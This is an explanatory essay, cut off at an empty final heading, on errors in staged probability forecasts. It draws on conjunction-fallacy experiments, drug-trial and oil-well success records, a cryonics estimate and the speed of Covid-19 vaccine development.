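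The card and ball experiments had correct answers, and people who learned a fact came closer to them than people who supposed it. This supports Yudkowsky's guess that people do worse when supposing, but the rest of his guess is conjecture. None of these experiments asked people to suppose several successes at once, so nobody has measured whether the shortfall grows with each added success. The experiments also didn't test whether a failure of imagination caused the shortfall, or whether experienced forecasters make the same error on questions they know well.

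### Overestimating the whole

If forecasters revise too little for earlier successes, staged forecasts will tend to be too low. Older research seems to suggest the opposite, because it finds that people overestimate the chance that several things will all happen.

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Their choices implied that they relied too much on the probability of each event when judging a series. They therefore overestimated the chance that every event would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would. A forecaster makes the second error by overlooking how much several alternative routes raise the chance of success.

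Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, measured the error with boxes of marbles. In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw 40 marbles, some solid and some striped, from each of five boxes. The students then judged the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, or a particular kind from each of two boxes. On average, they overestimated the chances for single marbles by 0.03 and for pairs by 0.18. About half the time, they committed the conjunction fallacy by rating a pair as more probable than the less likely of its two marbles. After seeing another 40 marbles from each box, they ranked the pairs better but still overestimated their chances by 0.17.

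The main problem was therefore combining the probabilities. Many of the students seem to have taken an average that gave more weight to the lower probability. If the chances are 50% and 80%, and the lower one gets four-fifths of the weight, this gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 80% = 56%, instead of the correct 40%.

In a second experiment, 20 of 41 students could see their own estimates for the single marbles while they judged the pairs. They overestimated the pairs by an average of 0.08, compared with 0.20 for the 21 who relied on memory. Averaging predicted students' answers better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 who relied on memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their estimates. In the last round, eight of those 20 rarely rated a pair as more probable than the less likely of its two marbles, while six did so more than 90% of the time.

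A good story can produce the same mistake. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group gave an average probability of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave an average of 0.47% that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although that outcome can't happen without a suspension of relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have thought of.

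Tversky and Kahneman also tested how much the link between the two parts of a combined event mattered. They asked students whether a man picked at random for a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second can't be more likely than the first, but 58% chose it. When they paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, the share choosing the combination fell to 29%.

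Averaging can't explain all of these answers, because an average of two probabilities can't be higher than both of them. Yet when Tversky and Kahneman asked about a runner, 48% of students thought he was more likely to both run a fast second half and finish the mile in under four minutes than to do either one. Averaging seems to describe the answers about marbles better than those about stories.

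People overestimated the link between two events in the stories, while the supposers in the swing-state experiment almost ignored it. One possible reason is that the stories included both a cause and its effect, whereas the students had to think of the swing states' common cause, Clinton's popularity, themselves. None of these studies tested that explanation, but if it is right, it would matter for staged forecasts, which usually name the hurdles but not what they have in common.

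### Judging the same event whole and in stages

The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because the older experiments asked people to judge a whole outcome directly instead of in stages. Zhao, Shah and Osherson (2009) collected both kinds of judgment about the same events in *On the provenance of judgments of conditional probability*.

In their first experiment, 45 students saw sets of 20 coloured shapes for a second at a time. For a given set, they might estimate what share of the shapes were red, what share of the red shapes were square, and what share of all the shapes were red squares. The third answer is a direct estimate of the share of red squares, and multiplying the average answers to the first two questions gives an indirect estimate of the same share.

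| Correct share | Judged directly | Built from two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 11% |
| 40% | 50% | 37% |
| 80% | 80% | 71% |

The students overestimated the two smaller shares when they judged them directly, and their staged estimates were closer. Their direct estimate of the largest share was correct, but their staged estimate was too low. The true values of its two stages were 90% and 89%, and the students said 86% and 82%. Together, these small errors lowered the result by nine points. Two stages were therefore enough for the same group to make both errors, overestimating when they judged directly and underestimating when they judged in stages.

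The gap was larger for real future events. Zhao, Shah and Osherson asked 557 people online about 12 pairs of events, and each person judged only one version of each pair. One pair was NASA merging with the European Space Agency by 2030 and humans walking on Mars by 2050. On average, people gave the merger a 45% chance and, assuming it happened, gave the Mars landing a 50% chance. Multiplying these gives 22.5%, but people who directly judged the chance of both events happening gave it 47%. Across all 12 pairs, direct judgments averaged 43%, while the multiplied figures averaged 21%.

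The higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. For another pair of events, people estimated the chance that humans would both discover extraterrestrial life and colonise another world by 2016. Their direct estimate was 46%, and the staged estimate was 25%. Neither event happened, and few astronomers would have put the chance of both at even 1%.

People seem to have answered "about even" to almost anything they knew little about. The averages were 46% for the first event, 45% for the second given the first, and 43% for both together. For someone who answers like this, the number of stages determines the forecast, and a low final number reflects no more knowledge than a single answer of 50%.

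### Splitting an event into parts

In the same experiment, when people judged an event as separate possibilities, their probabilities added up to more than the probability they gave the event itself. The merger must either be followed by a Mars landing by 2050 or not, so those two probabilities should add up to the probability of the merger. People gave 47% to a merger with a landing and 43% to a merger without one, a total of 90%, but they gave the merger itself 45%. The same thing happened in all 12 pairs, with an average of 85% for the parts combined and 46% for the whole.

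Zhao and colleagues trace the discovery of this effect to a 1978 study of fault trees by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein. A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something can fail, such as the reasons a car might not start. The study found that estimates of failure depend on how the tree presents the problem. Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, explains this by treating a judged probability as a measure of the evidence that a description brings to mind. A more specific description can bring to mind evidence that a general one doesn't. For example, people estimating the chance that a car won't start may not think of a blocked fuel line unless it is listed as a cause.

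A staged forecast can inflate the estimated chance of failure in this way, because it lists each hurdle as a separate way to fail. If somebody gave a project a 30% chance of failing, and listing the possible causes separately inflated that figure by the same proportion as in the 12 pairs, it would rise to about 55%, and the chance of success would fall from 70% to about 45%. Kaufman's many categories of "other" had a similar effect. But people who judge a project as a whole may overlook causes of failure that a list would remind them of, so the higher figure isn't always wrong.

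Splitting an event up can also make the total probability too low. Zhao and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of Italian students gave the probability that the cathedral in Milan is taller than Notre Dame in Paris, while another group gave the probability that Notre Dame is taller. The students knew that the heights were different, so the two probabilities should have added up to 1, but the average answers totaled only 0.72. Later versions of support theory allow for totals that are too high or too low. A forecaster therefore can't apply a standard correction for splitting, and these experiments, which mostly split an event in two, can't show how large the error would be for an event split into ten parts.

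### Ten cautious numbers

Small errors in the probability of each stage have a large effect on the forecast when there are many stages. If each of ten stages has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all of them succeed is 11%. At 90% each, it is 35%, and at 95% it is 60%. Most people would find it hard to say whether a particular stage had a 90% or a 95% chance, but choosing 95% for every stage instead of 90% nearly doubles the forecast.

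The reason is that lowering the chance of success at each stage from 95% to 90% doubles the chance of failure, from 5% to 10%. When failure is unlikely at each stage, doubling its chance roughly squares the chance that every stage succeeds. The square of 60% is 36%, close to the true 35%, and the square of 35% is 12%, close to the true 11%.

The ball experiments suggest roughly how much caution to expect. Suppose the correct probability of passing each of ten stages is 95%, which makes the correct probability of passing all ten 60%. If people shrink the 95% as they did after seeing a ball, with an exponent of 0.76, they will say 90% for each stage, and multiplying the unrounded figures gives 36%. If they shrink it as they did for a ball they only supposed, with an exponent of 0.63, they will say 86%, which gives 23%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that people judge the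 stages of a project as they judge bags of balls. The same person might still be too optimistic when judging the whole project directly. Someone who averages the ten 95% figures instead of multiplying them will say 95%.

Errors that go in both directions partly cancel, so they distort the product much less. If each of ten stages has a 90% chance and a forecaster says 85% for five of them and 95% for the other five, the product is 34%, almost the same as the correct 35%. The supposers in the first card experiment seem to have made errors of this kind. The supposers in the swing-state experiment tended to err in one direction, and such errors grow with each stage.

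A preference for middling numbers makes a staged forecast too low only if most of the correct probabilities are high. When the stages are hard, it makes the forecast too high. For example, four stages with a 20% chance each have a 0.16% chance of all succeeding. A forecaster who is reluctant to go below 30% for any stage will estimate 0.81%, about five times the correct figure.

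## Records from drug development and oil exploration

Thousands of projects in drug development and oil exploration have faced the same hurdles, and records show which projects cleared them. A forecaster can therefore count how many of the projects that cleared the first hurdles also cleared the next, instead of guessing. A drug's development usually stops at its first failure, so records of later stages cover only drugs that passed the earlier ones. Oil records can also show what happened after a failure, because a company can drill again after a dry well.

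### Success rates in drug trials

*Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the three phases in which a company tests a new drug on people after testing it on cells and animals. In Phase I, the company generally gives rising doses to a few healthy volunteers, mainly to check that the drug is safe. In Phase II, it gives the drug to a small number of patients to find out whether it works and at what dose. In Phase III, it gives the chosen dose to more patients. The company then applies to a regulator for approval.

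*Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, reports how often drugs succeed at each step. It covers 10,954 programmes between 2014 and 2023, each of them one drug for one disease. The last column of the table gives the product of the success rates for the remaining steps.

| Hurdle | Share of programmes reaching it that clear it | Chance of approval on reaching it |
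|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 47.3% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | 28.0% | 14% |
| Phase III | 55.0% | 50% |
| Regulator's review | 91.8% | 92% |

The rates can be multiplied because each is already conditional on clearing the earlier hurdles. They don't climb steadily, as they would under Laplace's rule. Phase II is the hardest hurdle because it is usually the first serious test of whether the drug works, and a safe drug may do nothing. A forecaster who raised a drug's chance of passing phase II above 47% after it passed phase I would have moved in the wrong direction.

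The 6.7% combines the rates at which drugs passed each phase during the same ten years, rather than following one group of drugs from start to finish. A drug in phase III in 2014 had typically passed phase I some years earlier, when passing was easier. The phase I success rate was over 75% in 2006–08 and has since fallen below 40%. Chancellor explains that companies increasingly enrol patients in phase I and look for early signs that the drug works, so they drop weak candidates sooner.

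The success rates for phases II and III fell too, though by less, even though the drugs entering them had survived this stricter test. Chancellor suggests that companies have already developed the easier drugs, that new ones have to compete with many approved treatments, and that more programmes are now for cancer, where the chance of approval from phase I is only 4.7%. A conditional probability can therefore fall even when the condition becomes more demanding, if the projects entering at the start have become weaker or their task has become harder.

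Clearing a phase also means only that the company took the drug further. Chancellor reports that lack of a market is a leading reason for stopping, so some of the drugs that failed might have worked. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), who used data on more than 21,000 compounds in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that databases curated by the industry may suffer from selection bias. Chancellor's figures come from such a database, although the sample is large. The figures are probably still roughly current, since Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, found that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before.

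### Why the phase III rate applies only to survivors

The 55% success rate for phase III covers only drugs that companies chose to take forward after phase II. *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?* gives this selection as one possible reason why phase III trials succeed more often than phase II trials, and the greater commitment that an expensive trial demands as another.

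Of 1,000 drugs that enter phase II, 280 pass, and 154 of those (55%) pass phase III. If companies had instead sent all 1,000 straight to phase III, the same 154 would have passed, together with any of the 720 rejected drugs that would have succeeded there. If one in twenty of the rejected drugs had succeeded, they would have added 36, for a total of 190, or 19%. The rate for all 1,000 would reach 55% only if the rejected drugs were as likely to succeed as those that passed phase II.

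A forecaster who pictured an ordinary phase II drug attempting phase III would therefore estimate a 19% chance of success, but the correct figure for the chain rule is the 55% chance for drugs that passed phase II. The 19% figure would be right under an intervention, such as a law that forced companies to put every drug through phase III. A drug in phase III has normally passed phase II, but only because of how companies choose which drugs to advance.

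The one in twenty is invented, and nobody can replace it with a real count because companies rarely run phase III trials on drugs they have rejected. The records give P(B|A) but not P(B|not A). That is enough to multiply the phases' success rates together, but not to measure how strongly success at one phase depends on success at another. To measure that, researchers need a fact about the drugs that might affect several phases and that they can look up for both failed and successful drugs.

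### Genetic evidence as a shared cause

One such fact is whether human genetics links the disease to the drug's target, which is usually a protein that the drug acts on. If people who inherit an unusual version of the gene for that protein get the disease more or less often than others, the protein is probably involved in the disease, and a drug that acts on it has a better chance of working.

Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, compared the success of drug programmes with and without genetic support. They took 29,476 pairs of a target and a disease from a database of drug programmes added since 2000 and checked them against 81,939 known links between genes and traits. A pair counted as supported if the target's gene was linked to the same disease or a very similar one. Of the pairs, 2,166 (7.3%) were supported, and these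 were 2.6 times as likely as the others to get from phase I to the market.

In most areas of medicine, genetic support made the most difference in phases II and III and the least in phase I. This fits what the phases test, since a protein's role in a disease affects whether the drug will work but has little bearing on whether healthy volunteers can tolerate it. The 2.6 is the product of the ratios for the three steps from phase I to the market, so an average ratio of about 1.4 per step is enough to produce it.

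Other studies found the same pattern. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, found higher success in phases II and III for drugs with genetically supported targets. *Leveraging large-scale multi-omics evidences to identify therapeutic targets from genome-wide association studies* reported risk ratios of 1.20 for phase I, 1.26 for phase II and 2.07 for phase III for targets whose genes have probably harmful variants. This study used the same company's drug data as Minikel and colleagues, so it isn't an independent check. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* found that trials that had stopped early had 27% lower odds of having genetic support.

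Researchers discovered most of the genetic evidence after the programmes it supports had begun. Genetic support was therefore an unknown shared cause, of the kind described earlier, for the people running those trials, and we can calculate how much it should have changed their forecasts after a success. Suppose that 7% of drugs have genetic support, that it multiplies the chance of clearing each hurdle by 1.4, and that nothing else connects the hurdles. Among drugs that clear one hurdle, the share with genetic support rises from 7% to 9.5%. If the average chance of clearing the next hurdle was 50%, it rises to 50.5%.

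A cause can therefore matter greatly for the drugs that have it but hardly change the odds for a drug the forecaster knows nothing else about. Whether the target drives the disease must be a more important shared cause, and genetic support is an imperfect sign of it. The sign seems to work better when researchers can be surer which gene is responsible. Minikel and colleagues found a ratio of 3.7 instead of 2.6 for diseases caused by a single gene, and they think this greater certainty is probably part of the reason.

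Most supported drugs still fail. If supported drugs in Chancellor's programmes were 2.6 times as likely to succeed, and 7% of the programmes had support, the overall 6.7% chance of success would imply a chance of about 16% for supported drugs and 6% for the rest.

How much a company would gain by choosing its targets this way is also uncertain. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* points out that the early studies looked back at drugs that companies had mostly chosen for non-genetic reasons. King and colleagues found that the advantage held for later outcomes, but only for single-gene evidence.

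Minikel and colleagues add that their ratio applies to drugs that have already reached clinical trials, not to every gene linked to a disease. In type 2 diabetes, drugs on the market act on 4 of the 19 genes (21%) behind single-gene forms of the disease, but on only 2 of the 645 genes (0.3%) that two large recent studies had newly linked to it.

### How geologists estimate the chance of finding oil

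An oil well succeeds only if the rock below it meets several conditions. It must include a source rock, whose buried organic matter turned into oil or gas, and a reservoir rock porous enough to hold it. The layers must form a trap where the oil collects, with a seal of tight rock on top to keep it in. The trap must also have formed before the oil arrived. *A Process for Valuation of Exploration Prospects* describes the usual method of estimating the chance of success, which is to give each condition a probability and multiply the probabilities.

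This is a staged forecast without any waiting. The rock met or failed these conditions millions of years ago, so the geologist can consider them in any order, and none has to be met by a deadline.

The method has the same weakness as Silver's. *Explicating a gut feel* gives the example of a prospect with a 50% chance each of having an adequate trap, seal, source and reservoir, and of containing oil. Multiplying these five chances gives about 3%. The guidelines in USGS's *U.S. Geological Survey World Petroleum Assessment 2000* point out that geologists who know little about an element don't have to give it a 50% chance.

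Prospects in the same area often depend on the same source rock. Geologists call a group of prospects with common geology a play, and many geologists split each prospect's chance of success into two parts. The shared chance is the probability that the play's common elements are present. The specific chance is the probability that the prospect has everything else it needs, given that the common elements are present.

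If the shared chance is 0.5 and the specific chance is 0.4, each prospect has a 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%, chance of success before anyone drills. Among 100 such areas with two prospects each, 50 would have a working source rock. The first well would find oil in 20 of those and be dry in the other 30, and it would also be dry in all 50 areas without a source.

If the first well finds oil, the area must have a source, so the chance for the second prospect rises from 20% to 40%. Of the 80 areas where the first well is dry, only 30 have a source. The second prospect contains oil in 40% of those 30, or 12, so its chance after a dry first well is 12 out of 80, or 15%. A discovery raises the forecast by 20 points while a dry well lowers it by only 5, because a dry well was the more likely result.

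The same method gives the chance for the next prospect after other results.

| Earlier wells in the area | Chance for the next prospect |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One discovery | 40% |
| Two discoveries | 40% |
| One dry well, cause unknown | 15% |
| Two dry wells, causes unknown | 11% |
| Three dry wells, causes unknown | 7% |
| One dry well, no source rock in the area | 0% |
| One dry well, source rock working | 40% |

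A second discovery doesn't change the forecast because the first one already resolved the only uncertainty that the prospects share. Under Laplace's rule, by contrast, each success raises the odds a little further. In practice, a geologist would also be unsure about the 0.4, so a second discovery would usually raise the forecast somewhat.

The last two rows show why companies investigate their failures. The 15% is an average of areas where further drilling is pointless and areas where it is as promising as after a discovery. Once a company knows which condition the dry well failed, it can use the chance for the relevant kind of area instead of the average. AAPG Explorer's *Turning dry holes from disasters to exploration wisdom* describes how geologists identify the failed condition by comparing their forecasts with what the well found. Oil traces in a dry well with a leaky seal, for example,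 are evidence that the area has a source of oil. In *Use of New Information in the Evaluation of Yet-to-Find Resources*, a large enough discovery raises the shared chance to 1.0 for similar geology nearby, and a dry well can raise it too.

### Drilling decisions that depend on an earlier well

Modeling the dependence between wells as a shared factor that is either present or absent is often too crude. Bickel, Smith and Meyer (2008), in *Modeling Dependence Among Geologic Risks in Sequential Exploration Decisions*, give an example in which success at one well raises the chance of success at a second from 48.9% to 66.1%, and failure lowers it to 39.7%. Drilled alone, the first well has an expected loss of $1.86 million and the second $2.88 million, so a company that treated them as unrelated would drill neither. If it instead drills the second well first, and the other only if it finds oil,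 its expected profit is $1.91 million.

With more wells, the conditional probabilities soon become too hard to judge. Bickel and colleagues give the example of asking a geologist for the chance of success at a fifth well if the first and fourth had failed and the second and third had succeeded. Five wells with three geological conditions each have about 33,000 possible combinations of results. Bickel and colleagues therefore ask the experts only about pairs of wells, such as the chance of a good seal at one given a good seal at the other. A computer then finds the probabilities that match those answers and keep the results as close to independent as those answers allow.

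This choice is deliberately cautious, since it assumes no more dependence than the experts' answers require. It could therefore understate how much several successes together should raise the odds. But it spares people from having to imagine many earlier results at once, as they must in staged forecasts.

Experienced geologists sometimes revise too little even when they already have the evidence. In a comment reported by the industry magazine GEO ExPro, Stuart Archer of the oil company Harbour Energy described colleagues who would not give a shared condition a probability of 1. His example was the Kimmeridge Clay, the main source rock of the central and northern North Sea. His colleagues hesitated even where nearby fields were already producing oil from it. This is one person's recollection. Such caution would lower a forecast by 27% if geologists gave a probability of 0.9 to each of three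 conditions that were already certain.

### Predicted and actual drilling results

Oil companies write down their estimates before they drill, so anyone with access can check them against the results. The consultancy Westwood concludes that the industry has generally underestimated the chance of finding oil or gas and overestimated how much a successful well would find. Of 220 discoveries since 2008, 78% were smaller than the company's median estimate. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* compared estimates with results in Norway for 1998–2007 and found that companies had overstated the resources by a factor of 2.5.

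Geologists would underestimate the chance of success if they set the probability of each condition a little too low and then multiplied. But underestimating the chance and overestimating the amount may partly be the same error. Suppose a company gives a prospect a 20% chance, meaning the chance of a large field, but the records count even a small find as a success. The company will seem too pessimistic about the chance and too optimistic about the amount, even if it judged the chance of a large field correctly.

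It takes many wells to check whether estimated chances of success are accurate. If a company's prospects each have a true chance of 20%, there is an 11% probability that ten wells will yield no discoveries and a 12% probability that they will yield four or more. SPE Norway presents simulations with chances from 10% to 50% in which the first ten results are too erratic to tell the levels apart. *Benchmarking exploration predictions and performance using 20+ yr of drilling results*, by Rudolph and Goulding, compares predictions with results for ExxonMobil's exploration wells from 1994 to 2015. Success rates can change over periods that long. Milkov (2019) puts the Norwegian industry's rate at about 20% originally and 40–50% some 50 years later, so an average over the whole period would be too low for a well today.

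A company's predicted success rates can match the actual rates perfectly even if it has handled dependence incorrectly. In the 100 areas of the earlier example, a company that gave all 200 prospects a 20% chance would expect 40 discoveries and, on average, get them. But if it thought the prospects were independent, it would expect two discoveries in only 4 of the areas, when the true figure is 8. To detect the mistake, someone has to sort the second wells by the result of the first. The second wells succeed 40% of the time after a discovery and 15% after a failure, while the company predicted 20% in both cases.

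Such a comparison needs care because companies decide whether to drill the second well after seeing the results of the first. Edison Group's investor research paper *Made a discovery?* puts the chance of further discoveries after a first one at about 50%, and the chance of a failure followed by a success at only 1%. The 1% is so low partly because many companies gave up after a failure. Those that carried on probably had a reason, such as signs of oil in the dry well, so their later success rate would overstate the chances of an average prospect whose neighbour was dry.

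A success can also be a poor guide if it happened for reasons the geologist didn't foresee. Milkov quotes Albino Quadrelli of the Italian oil company AGIP, who attributed 74% of about 200 successful wells to "mere chance" because the predictions made before drilling had been badly wrong. A well that misses its intended reservoir but finds oil in another layer is a discovery, but it may make neighbouring prospects in the intended reservoir look worse.

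### From repeated cases to a single one

When a forecaster has data from only a few wells, *A practical guide to the use of success versus failure statistics* recommends using Laplace's rule instead of the raw success rate. After three discoveries in four wells, the rule gives a 67% chance of success for the next well, compared with a raw rate of 75%. The guide also warns that past counts aren't appropriate for every prospect.

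Choosing which cases to count is harder. In Chancellor's data, a drug entering phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval across all diseases, but 19.1% across blood diseases. A forecaster with a genetically supported drug for a blood disease can't simply multiply 19.1% by 2.6, because the 19.1% already includes some supported drugs and Minikel and colleagues found a ratio above 3 in that field. Counting only supported drugs for blood diseases would be better, but there are far fewer of those, and each further detail leaves fewer still. Forecasters had few cases comparable to the Covid-19 vaccines, because hardly any earlier programme could match their combination of money and urgency.

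A forecaster can apply the geologists' method to an event with no close precedents, but can't use their numbers. Silver could have split each of his 50% figures into a shared chance that Republican voters would accept a candidate like Trump, and a specific chance that Trump would pass that stage if they did. A shared chance of 60% and a specific chance of 83% give 50% for any single stage, as do 90% and 56%. But once Trump has passed the first four stages, the first split gives him a 69% chance of passing the last two, and the second gives him 31%. A geologist can choose between such splits by counting how many similar areas had a source rock, but Silver had only six or eight comparable candidates, all of whom had lost.

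## Cases in which the remaining obstacles shrank, and one in which they did not

A forecaster with no similar cases to count has to take the obstacles one at a time and work out what would remain if the earlier ones were overcome. Jeff Kaufman tried to do this for cryonics, which has no such cases because nobody has ever revived a frozen person.

### Cryonics

Kaufman was deciding whether to sign up for cryonics, which would cost him about $300 a year. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), he reported that people he knew had put the chance of it working anywhere from one in two to less than one in a million, without giving reasons. He therefore listed everything he could think of that might go wrong and gave each item a probability. He would have paid about $10,000 a year for certain revival, so signing up was worth the price only if the chance of revival was at least 1 in 33.

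The version he posted on the forum LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?*, has 31 hurdles in four groups.

| Group | Hurdles | Examples, with the chance of failure | Chance of clearing the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | Mistakes in the paperwork (3%); freezing doesn't preserve enough of the brain (50%) | 14% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | Everybody dies (30%); society falls apart (20%) | 20% |
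| Revival | 10 | Nobody develops a way to read the brain (50%); a simulation costs too much to run (5%) | 7% |
| Anything else | 1 | – | 95% |

Multiplying the unrounded figures gives 0.18%, or 1 in 567.

Kaufman's 5% already allows for progress in computing. He thought that people in the future would probably revive him as a computer program, and in 2011 nobody could have afforded to run one that complex. But as he later told Yudkowsky, a world that got that far would probably have cheap computers. If he had assumed 2011 prices and a 90% chance of failure at this step, his total would have been about 1 in 5,400.

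Kaufman revised some neighbouring obstacles less. He gave a 20% chance that nobody would ever develop the technology to simulate people, even assuming somebody had already read his brain, and he later raised this to 40%. Yet in *Cryonics Probabilties*, the spreadsheet where he kept his later numbers, he asked why anybody would read a brain without having the technology to run it. A reader thought the 30% chance that nobody would want to run him seemed too high if somebody already cared about the information in his brain. Kaufman answered that a future society might extract only what it needed, or might run him just long enough to ask a few questions. The right revision therefore depends on why somebody would have read his brain. If they did it to revive him, the later obstacles nearly disappear, but if they were historians looking for facts about the 21st century, most remain.

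Revising his estimates for every hurdle in the revival group would have raised the overall chance more than revising just one. If each hurdle were half as likely to stop him as he thought, the chance of clearing the group would rise from 7% to 30%, and the overall chance to about 1 in 127. That is more than four times his estimate, but still too low for him to sign up.

Yudkowsky called Kaufman's list an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the multiple-stage fallacy. As Kaufman quotes him, he objected that the list used stand-alone probabilities, ignored alternative routes, and invited readers to choose middling numbers. He was wrong about the stand-alone probabilities, because Kaufman's were conditional, but the format is easy to misread. A reader of the spreadsheet asked how Kaufman's own cryonics company could be less likely to fail than all cryonics companies together. Kaufman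 replied that the line about his own company came after the one about all companies, so its probability assumed that at least one company had survived.

Kaufman said he could see only one serious path, scanning the frozen body. He gave doctors less than a 0.1% chance of repairing the body instead, because the chemicals that protect the tissue during freezing are so toxic. He had also allowed a 1% chance that his company would have no room for him. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that cryonics companies had taken each other's patients before, so room at his own company wasn't a necessary step. Removing that step hardly changes his overall estimate.

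The charge about middling numbers was the most damaging because Kaufman conceded that his "other" entries were too large. Without them, his total would have been 1 in 147 instead of 1 in 567. He removed most of their effect in a later version. He denied that he had listed extra stages to get a low answer. He had hoped that cryonics would work, and had settled on 1 in 33 before building the model.

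The list was useful for finding out where people disagreed. In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012), Kaufman described putting his questions to five people on a bus from New York. Their totals ranged from 1 in 2 to 1 in 44, while his own had fallen to 1 in 1,500. He and the others differed most on whether freezing preserves enough of the brain. He gave a 95% chance that it doesn't, because a neuroscientist had written that freezing irretrievably destroys details of the connections between brain cells. The others gave between 0% and 60%. If he had used 33%, as the person with the 1 in 44 total did, his own total would have been about 1 in 110. Success at the later hurdles can't shrink this one, because cheap computers can't recover information that was lost at freezing.

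A direct estimate came out much higher than Kaufman's staged one. *What is the probability of cryonics working?* reports that 436 users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, collectively gave someone who died and was frozen that day a 5.8% chance of waking up. Kaufman's 2011 numbers give about 0.27% if the nine hurdles before freezing are left out. Nobody can yet say which estimate is more accurate. Kaufman defended staged estimates by pointing to businesses that predict sales this way, but those businesses can check their predictions every month.

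### Covid-19 vaccines

Forecasters of Covid-19 vaccines found out within a year how accurate they had been. On 30 April 2020, the New York Times published *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?*, a timeline divided into stages. Thompson (2020) wrote there that no entirely new vaccine had ever taken less than four years, that a vaccine factory usually took about five years to build, and that approval typically took a full year. World Economic Forum (2020) gave the usual length of each trial phase and predicted how much the pandemic would shorten it.

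| Step | Usual time | Expectation in April 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase II | 2–3 years | 8 months | Pfizer combined it with phase III |
| Phase III | 2–4 years | Perhaps combined with phase II | First results after 15 weeks |
| Regulator's review | 1–2 years | A few months | About a month |
| Factory | About 5 years | Built or converted during the trials | First doses ready on authorisation |

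If these four steps are done one after another, their usual times add up to 10 to 14 years. The chart in *How Long Will a Vaccine Really Take?* also included the earlier research and contrasted a "current hope" of August 2021 with a "typical reality" of May 2036.

Scientists shared the virus's genetic sequence on 12 January 2020, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*. Moderna and Pfizer began their large trials on 27 July. *COVID-19 vaccine perceptions in the initial phases of US vaccine roll-out* dates Pfizer's announcement of 90% efficacy to 9 November. Britain authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December, eight months before the hopeful date on the chart and more than 15 years before the typical one.

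### Why the steps were so much shorter

Much of the decade that vaccine development usually takes is spent waiting, to avoid wasting money. Hanney, Wooding and colleagues explained this in *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (June 2020), before any COVID-19 vaccine candidate had finished its trials. Later trials cost far more than earlier ones, and about 90% of vaccine candidates fail, so companies prefer to see the results of one phase before paying for the next. Projects also wait in line for funding and ethical approval. Hanney and colleagues listed four ways to save time: spending more, doing steps in parallel, starting a step before knowing whether the previous one has succeeded, and improving procedures.

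Companies normally wait for trial results before building a vaccine factory, but in a pandemic it can be worth building one first. Suppose a factory costs $500 million and its vaccine has a 20% chance of working. Building it before the results come in wastes $400 million on average, which is too much for a company that wants to sell an ordinary vaccine a little sooner. But if the disease is costing a country $10 billion a week, a 20% chance of saving one week is worth $2 billion, so the government should pay for the factory immediately. Bill Gates said his foundation would fund factories for seven vaccines, although he expected to use two at most.

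A forecaster could therefore have predicted that a promising candidate would attract this money. In April, Thompson had already described most of what would happen, including overlapping trials, converted factories and an emergency authorisation for essential workers before the end of the year. But he wrote that nobody could fast-track approval, and expected it to take months. *The quest for more effective vaccine markets* describes how regulators worked with the companies throughout development, so much of the review was over before the final data arrived. It adds that the companies submitted more evidence of efficacy than is usual for a vaccine.

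A phase III vaccine trial has to continue until enough people catch the disease for researchers to compare the vaccinated and placebo groups, and money can't shorten that wait. Suppose researchers need 150 infections among the 15,000 people in the placebo group. If 1% of them catch the virus each month, the trial takes one month, but if only 0.1% do, it takes ten. The outbreak that created demand for a vaccine also made it quick to test, because the virus was common in late 2020. Thompson warned that this step might slow if the pandemic subsided.

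The developers also had a head start. Hanney and colleagues describe teams that had already worked on a vaccine for MERS, which is caused by a related virus. One of these teams, at Oxford, had been planning how to respond to an unknown future disease. Measuring the time from January 2020 leaves out these years of research.

There were also many vaccine candidates, with 22 in human trials in the summer of 2020, when Kane, Moyer and colleagues ran the survey reported in *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022). If each had had an independent 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would have been 90%. Many targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, so their chances were not independent. At least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation by the end of the year, which suggests that the shared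 conditions were favourable.

None of this guaranteed success. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA, which gives the body instructions for making part of the virus, and nobody had yet brought such a vaccine into general use. One professor told Thompson that his data showed a lower chance of approval and longer trials for this type of vaccine. HIV was also deadly and heavily researched, but after almost 40 years only a few vaccines had reached phase III trials, and one of them made the disease worse. Thompson saw reason to expect better this time because the new virus didn't seem to mutate much and belonged to a familiar family.

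### What the experts expected

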